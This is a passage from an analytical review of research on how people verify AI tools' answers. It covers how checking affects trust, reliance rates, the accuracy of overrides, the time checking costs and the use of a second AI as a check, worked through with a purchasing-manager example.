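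The medical questions offer slight evidence that voluntary checks can have a similar effect. Without any uncertainty display, participants rated their confidence in the AI at 4.20 for its right answers and 2.80 for its wrong ones. Warren and colleagues' participants, who had only a screenshot to judge from, rated right and wrong answers almost the same. The studies used different questions and people, but being able to check probably helped the first group distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, these ratings measure trust in particular answers, which may not carry over to trust in the tool.

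Offering people a way to check can raise trust even if they don't use it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied whether answers had citations, and whether those citations were relevant or came from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they came from other people's questions. Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (10%), and a check meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

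Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, either because they already doubted them, as the distrust view predicts, or because of what they saw when they checked. Answers with random citations that participants checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant source may have cancelled the benefit of having a citation, which would fit the view that people learn from checking. But participants chose which citations to check, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

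Designers in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) also reported more trust in an AI tool that offered sources, a double-check function and a way to compare answers. One trusted it more because they could still compare answers if the double-check failed. Another thought that tools without such functions seemed not to care whether their information was true. A firm that adds source links to its AI tool could therefore see trust scores rise while its managers check no more than before.

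Some people say they learn from their checks. For 12 of the 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, trust grew when the AI's results matched those from other tools and fell when they didn't. But in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 researchers found they had to re-establish trust through repeated checks. If each successful check supports only the answer being checked, a manager could check for years without trusting the tool much more.

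### Following people over time

Studies that question the same people more than once can show whether their trust rises or falls with experience. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students how their trust in an AI coding assistant had changed after brief use and again after extended use. They were more likely to report a rise after brief use and a fall after extended use. This is consistent with people learning from the errors they find, but a student's trust could also fall because the later work was harder. To connect the fall with checking, researchers would need to know how much each student had checked the assistant's answers between the two reports.

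Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German university three times over a longer period, about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants came to see AI as more reliable, but they became less confident that they could prove that its solutions to difficult problems were correct.

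Trust rose while people felt less able to check, but this is weak evidence against the view that checking builds trust. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people joined and left between them, so the changes could reflect who answered each time. The share of participants who thought about a problem and searched the internet before turning to ChatGPT grew from 14.3% (three people) to 39.1% (nine people). The researchers reported only descriptive figures and did not test whether any of the changes could be due to chance.

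Feeling able to prove an answer correct is also different from checking it. Someone who loses that confidence might check less because checking seems pointless, or might spend longer on each check. No study appears to have followed the same workers, whether managers or not, for months while measuring both how far they trust an AI tool and how often they check it.

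## Whether checking leads to better decisions

A check improves a decision only if it changes what the manager does. If a purchasing manager looks up the delivery records and then does what she would have done anyway, the check has taken time and at most made her more confident. It helps when it leads her to reject a wrong recommendation or accept a correct one she would have dismissed. It does harm if she misreads the records and rejects a correct recommendation.

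To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone, what the AI recommended, what the person finally decided and what the right answer was. Surveys of trust and checking don't record any of this, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

### Two rates for reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score reliance with two rates. They ask people for a decision, show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. They then set aside the cases in which the first decision already matched the advice. The rates are

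switching rate = times the person switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

holding rate = times the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". A low switching rate means underreliance, and a low holding rate means overreliance.

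Suppose the purchasing manager makes 100 decisions about whether to keep a supplier. In 30 of them she is wrong at first and the tool is right, and she switches to its answer in 18, so her switching rate is 60%. In another 10 she is right at first and the tool is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 6, so her holding rate is also 60%. In the other 60 she and the tool agree, and they are right in 50.

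She would have been right 60 times on her own. With the tool, she was right 74 times (18 + 6 + 50). The tool was right 80 times, so she would have done better still by following every recommendation.

She could change her behaviour in several ways:

| | Switching rate | Holding rate | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 60% (18 of 30) | 60% (6 of 10) | 74 |
| She doubts every answer more | 30% (9 of 30) | 90% (9 of 10) | 68 |
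| She trusts every answer more | 90% (27 of 30) | 30% (3 of 10) | 80 |
| She checks well | 90% (27 of 30) | 90% (9 of 10) | 86 |

More doubt nearly eliminates her overreliance, but she makes six more mistakes because she also rejects a lot of good advice. If the tool had been less accurate than she was, with 10 cases in which only it was right and 30 in which only she was, the same doubt would have led her to six more right decisions. Whether general distrust helps therefore depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the person using it.

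In the first three rows, the two rates add up to 120%. They would add up to 100% if she could not tell good advice from bad at all, since someone who switches in 40% of cases regardless of the advice holds in the other 60%. Becoming more doubtful or more trusting changes the two rates but not their total. Only the last row shows her getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which in this example takes more than 80 right decisions. They say this is possible only if some of the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. If the errors are random and the answers contain no sign of them, people should follow their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is more accurate. A check such as opening the delivery records can still expose these errors, because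 it adds evidence that the answer does not contain.

The two rates leave out the 60 cases in which the manager and the tool agree, including the 10 in which both are wrong. A good check might catch some of those 10 errors, so the rates can understate the benefit of checking.

Both rates also require managers to make a decision before seeing the recommendation, which they often don't do. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many people at work see the recommendation at the same time as the problem, and that those who do commit to an answer first may cling to it. A firm could calculate both rates if it asked managers to write down their own view before opening the tool, but this would also change how they decide.

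### Why more rejections can mean worse decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens when a person rejects some of an AI's recommendations on yes-or-no questions without being able to tell which are wrong:

expected accuracy = share followed × AI accuracy + share rejected × (1 − AI accuracy).

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. The person follows a right recommendation in 49% of cases and rejects a wrong one in 9%, so the final decision is right 58% of the time. That is 12 percentage points lower than if the person had followed every recommendation.

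With the same number of rejections, accuracy could have been anywhere from 40%, if managers had rejected only correct recommendations, to 100%, if they had rejected all the incorrect ones and no others. So how often managers overrule a tool is a poor measure of how well they supervise it.

The more accurate a tool is, the fewer of its recommendations a manager can usefully reject. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a manager rejects 25 of its 100 recommendations. Even if she catches all 10 errors, she has also rejected 15 right answers, so her accuracy is 85%. In general, anyone who rejects more than twice as many answers as the tool gets wrong will do worse than the tool.

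People can also reach the same final accuracy by using advice in different ways. In one of Schoeffer and colleagues' examples, people start out following a random half of the advice from an AI that is 70% accurate, and they are right half the time. With one decision aid, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they follow 90% and reject only correct advice. Both aids raise accuracy to 60%, the first by making people more selective and the second by making them follow more of the advice.

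This calculation assumes two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one always leads to the right one. A manager choosing among five replacement suppliers can reject a bad recommendation and still pick another bad supplier, so rejecting recommendations helps her even less.

Large companies do not seem to have settled how to decide when to overrule AI. For its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), KPMG asked 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion what triggers a decision to override an AI output. Between 29% and 47% of them chose each of the five triggers, so at least 29% said that overrides happen case by case without formal criteria. That can work if the leaders recognise errors, but a firm can only find out whether they do by recording whether the outputs it overrode were wrong.

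The leaders also relied heavily on people's ability to spot errors. Fifty-two percent said the main way to limit the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, was to have a person validate their outputs without overseeing every action. But 43% said a lack of oversight skills was one of the biggest challenges in using agents.

### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Researchers have tried many ways to make people more careful with AI advice, but several have instead made people more reluctant to use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, others saw the words the AI was least certain of highlighted, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

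Each of these reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. People followed both bad and good advice less often, like the manager who doubts every answer more. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations alone made people rely more on AI answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues, who also review this experiment, suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

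Similarly, people in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could follow the AI's path by eye. But citations help only people who use them, and the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

Explanations had mixed effects in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of input. They raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not help participants correct the AI. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants given explanations followed the advice more, whether or not it was right.

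Schemmer and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from an experiment with 200 people recruited through Prolific. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answers. They earned 12 cents for each right answer. For half the participants, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which it got wrong, so that participants would get plenty of bad advice to resist.

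| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 30% | 39% |
| Holding rate | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The switching rate rose by 9 points, which was just significant (p = 0.05). The holding rate fell slightly, but not significantly. Schemmer and colleagues argue that participants must have become more discerning, because people who had merely become more compliant would have kept their own answers less often. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to settle it. Judging from the reported test statistic, the true fall in the holding rate could be as large as 10 points.

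In the group without explanations, participants switched about as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). Their high rate of holding to their own answers against wrong advice therefore looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. That holding rate and the rate of switching to right advice add up to 101% in this group and 108% in the group with explanations, a modest gain on a task at which nobody did much better than guessing.

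The explanations changed how people used the advice, but stated trust was almost identical in the two groups. Someone who had only surveyed the participants would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported an intervention that improved appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six reported no clear effect. The helpful methods included second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Explanations based on examples or highlighted features made no difference overall, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. A poor impression of the AI was among the factors that made reliance worse, so a little distrust may not make managers more discerning.

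These counts are a rough guide, because the experiments used different tasks and scores. Seven also used a simulated AI, whose scripted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a real AI's.

Few experiments record how people worked as well as what they decided. In one that did, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and logged what 77 people did while solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. People who fell for few of the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully and work through the material in small steps. Those who fell for many tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the first reading and go back to the chatbot repeatedly. Some people hesitated over a false claim but accepted it anyway.

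This is some of the better evidence that careful work goes with fewer errors, but it can't show that the care prevented them. People who already knew more about a subject may have found it easier both to read closely and to spot errors.

### Moving too little towards good advice

Many of a manager's decisions are about amounts, such as how much to pay or how long a delivery will take. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance that a person moves from their first estimate towards the recommendation:

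weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate).

If the purchasing manager expects a delivery to take 20 days, the tool predicts 30 and she settles on 24, her weight of advice is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight doesn't show whether the change made her estimate more accurate. If the delivery takes 32 days, she has cut her error from 12 days to 8, but if it takes 18 days, she has raised it from 2 to 6.

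In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies in which people rated the creditworthiness of companies. Each study had three sessions. Participants made an estimate, then saw an AI's rating and chose whether to adjust their own. They later learned how accurate both had been.

*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary of their work, published by the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors. But most people stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the AI's. When the gap between the two was large, they were more likely to revise their estimate, but they closed a smaller share of the gap. With experience, their first estimates moved closer to what the AI would recommend, and their accuracy improved.

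The link between moving toward the AI's advice and accuracy is unsurprising, because Lee, Cho and colleagues had built an AI that could give more accurate advice than its users. With a worse AI, the people who moved furthest would have made the largest errors. So the studies show that people can underuse a good adviser, not that following AI is good judgement in general.

Participants favoured their own estimates slightly more when the advice came from a person than when it came from an AI, so their reluctance to take the AI's advice was not because the adviser was an AI. Replications with full-time employees had broadly similar results.

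Some holding back is sensible even when the AI is better. Suppose the purchasing manager's delivery estimates are typically off by 6 days and the tool's by 3, and that their errors are unrelated. If she moves a share w of the way towards the tool, her typical error is

√((1 − w)² × 6² + w² × 3²).

| Weight of advice | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 days |
| 0.4 | 3.8 days |
| 0.8 | 2.7 days |
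| 1 | 3.0 days |

If the manager moves her estimate 40% of the way to the tool's figure, she removes most of the avoidable error. The best weight to give the tool's figure is 0.8. This beats adopting the figure outright because her own estimate contains some information that the tool lacks. That advantage would shrink or disappear if she and the tool tended to make the same mistakes.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) turns this idea into a general standard. It compares people's decisions with the best that anyone could make by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. A manager who copies an excellent tool still falls short of that best if she knew anything useful herself.

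In one addition to the credit-rating studies, Lee, Cho and colleagues gave some participants the company's credit score from the year before, as something like a check on the AI's rating. When the old score was close to the AI's rating, people moved further towards the AI, and when the two conflicted, they fell back on their own view. They treated the old score as confirmation, which is reasonable up to a point. But it is a weak check, because it is most likely to mislead when a company's fortunes have just changed, which is when a lender most needs to know about the change.

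Outside the laboratory, people sometimes have good reason to overrule AI. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small business lending, loan officers add value to decisions made with AI through "soft information", which is knowledge that isn't in the data, such as how a business owner comes across in person. They destroy value when their interests differ from the bank's or when they have more information than they can process.

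The purchasing manager might overrule the tool because she knows that a supplier's late deliveries all date from a flood at its warehouse, or because she gets on well with the supplier's sales director. Only the first reason uses information that the tool never had, but both decisions would look the same in a log of overrides.

A chatbot that is accurate on its own can also fail to help the people using it. In a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), which Blanchard and colleagues review, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with the help of a chatbot. The chatbots identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when tested alone. People using them identified the conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used their ordinary resources.

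Underreliance may explain some of that gap, but people may also have described the symptoms poorly or missed the right answer among several the chatbot offered. More careful checking would have helped little with either problem. A manager who leaves the contract's renewal date out of her question will get a poor recommendation, and she won't find out why by checking the delivery records.

### The time that checking takes

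The earlier arithmetic on stakes and catch rates showed that even checks that improve decisions may take more time than they are worth. The most detailed recent figures on time come from Foxit, which sells document software and has an interest in showing that checking is a burden it can reduce. Its *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) reports a survey by Sapio Research of 400 senior executives responsible for introducing AI and 1,000 desk workers, all in the US and UK.

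| | Executives | Desk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Time AI saves per week | 4 h 36 min | 3 h 36 min |
| Time spent checking its output per week | 4 h 20 min | 3 h 50 min |
| Difference | 16 min gained | 14 min lost |
| Highly confident in AI output | 60% | 33% |

Foxit concludes that checking cancels out nearly all the time that AI saves. This conclusion depends on people's estimates of the time saved and the time spent checking. Both amounts are large, so a small error in either would reverse the result. If executives overestimated their checking by just 10%, their net gain would be 42 minutes instead of 16. Parry and colleagues found that people are poor at estimating how long they spend on digital tasks, so the survey can't establish whether either group gained or lost time.

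Some respondents may also have allowed for checking when they estimated how much time AI saves them, in which case subtracting the checking time would count it twice. The calculation also omits the value of catching errors. An executive who spends four hours checking and stops one bad contract from going out has not wasted that time. UnlikelyAI's estimate of what checking costs large UK businesses has the same weakness if it counts only the hours.

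In the survey, executives were almost twice as likely as desk workers to be highly confident in AI output, yet they reported spending half an hour more each week checking it. The distrust view predicts the opposite for people who differ only in trust. But Foxit found that confidence rises with frequency of use, so executives probably use AI more and have more output to check. For each hour that AI saved them, executives spent about 57 minutes checking and desk workers about 64, so executives may have checked a slightly smaller share of the output they received.

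### Using one AI to check another

Many of the business leaders in GWI's survey use a second AI tool to verify outputs, perhaps because consulting one takes only seconds. This check gives less protection if the two tools make the same mistakes.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks two tools the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each tool is right 90% of the time. She accepts the answer when they agree and checks the delivery records when they don't.

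| How many of the first tool's 10 errors the second repeats | Answers on which they agree | Wrong answers she accepts | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 82 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 94.4% |
| 10 (identical errors) | 100 | 10 | 90% |

When the two tools make unrelated errors, the second is a very good check. The manager opens the records 18 times and misses only one mistake. The second tool is useless if it makes the same errors as the first, but it feels more reassuring because the two never disagree. Frequent agreement could mean that both tools are excellent or that they make the same mistakes. She can find out which only by also checking some of the agreed answers against the records.

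Tools that were trained on similar material or use the same faulty company database are likely to fall in the lower rows. If the database has merged two suppliers with similar names, every tool that uses it will attribute the problem to the wrong one. The manager also makes the tools less independent if she pastes the first tool's answer into the second and asks whether it is right. It is safer to give the second tool the original question without the first tool's answer.

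When the two tools disagree in this example, the first is right only half the time, however much their errors overlap. A manager can use disagreements to decide which answers to check, but she still has to check them against the records. If she instead picks whichever answer sounds better, or asks a third tool that reads the same database, she gains very little.

Seeing several AI judgements side by side can even make people worse at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also compared a single combined recommendation with advice shown in separate parts. Participants who saw the parts were less likely to correctly override wrong advice. The experiment split up one system's advice rather than using rival tools, but a manager looking at three AI verdicts on the same supplier may react similarly.
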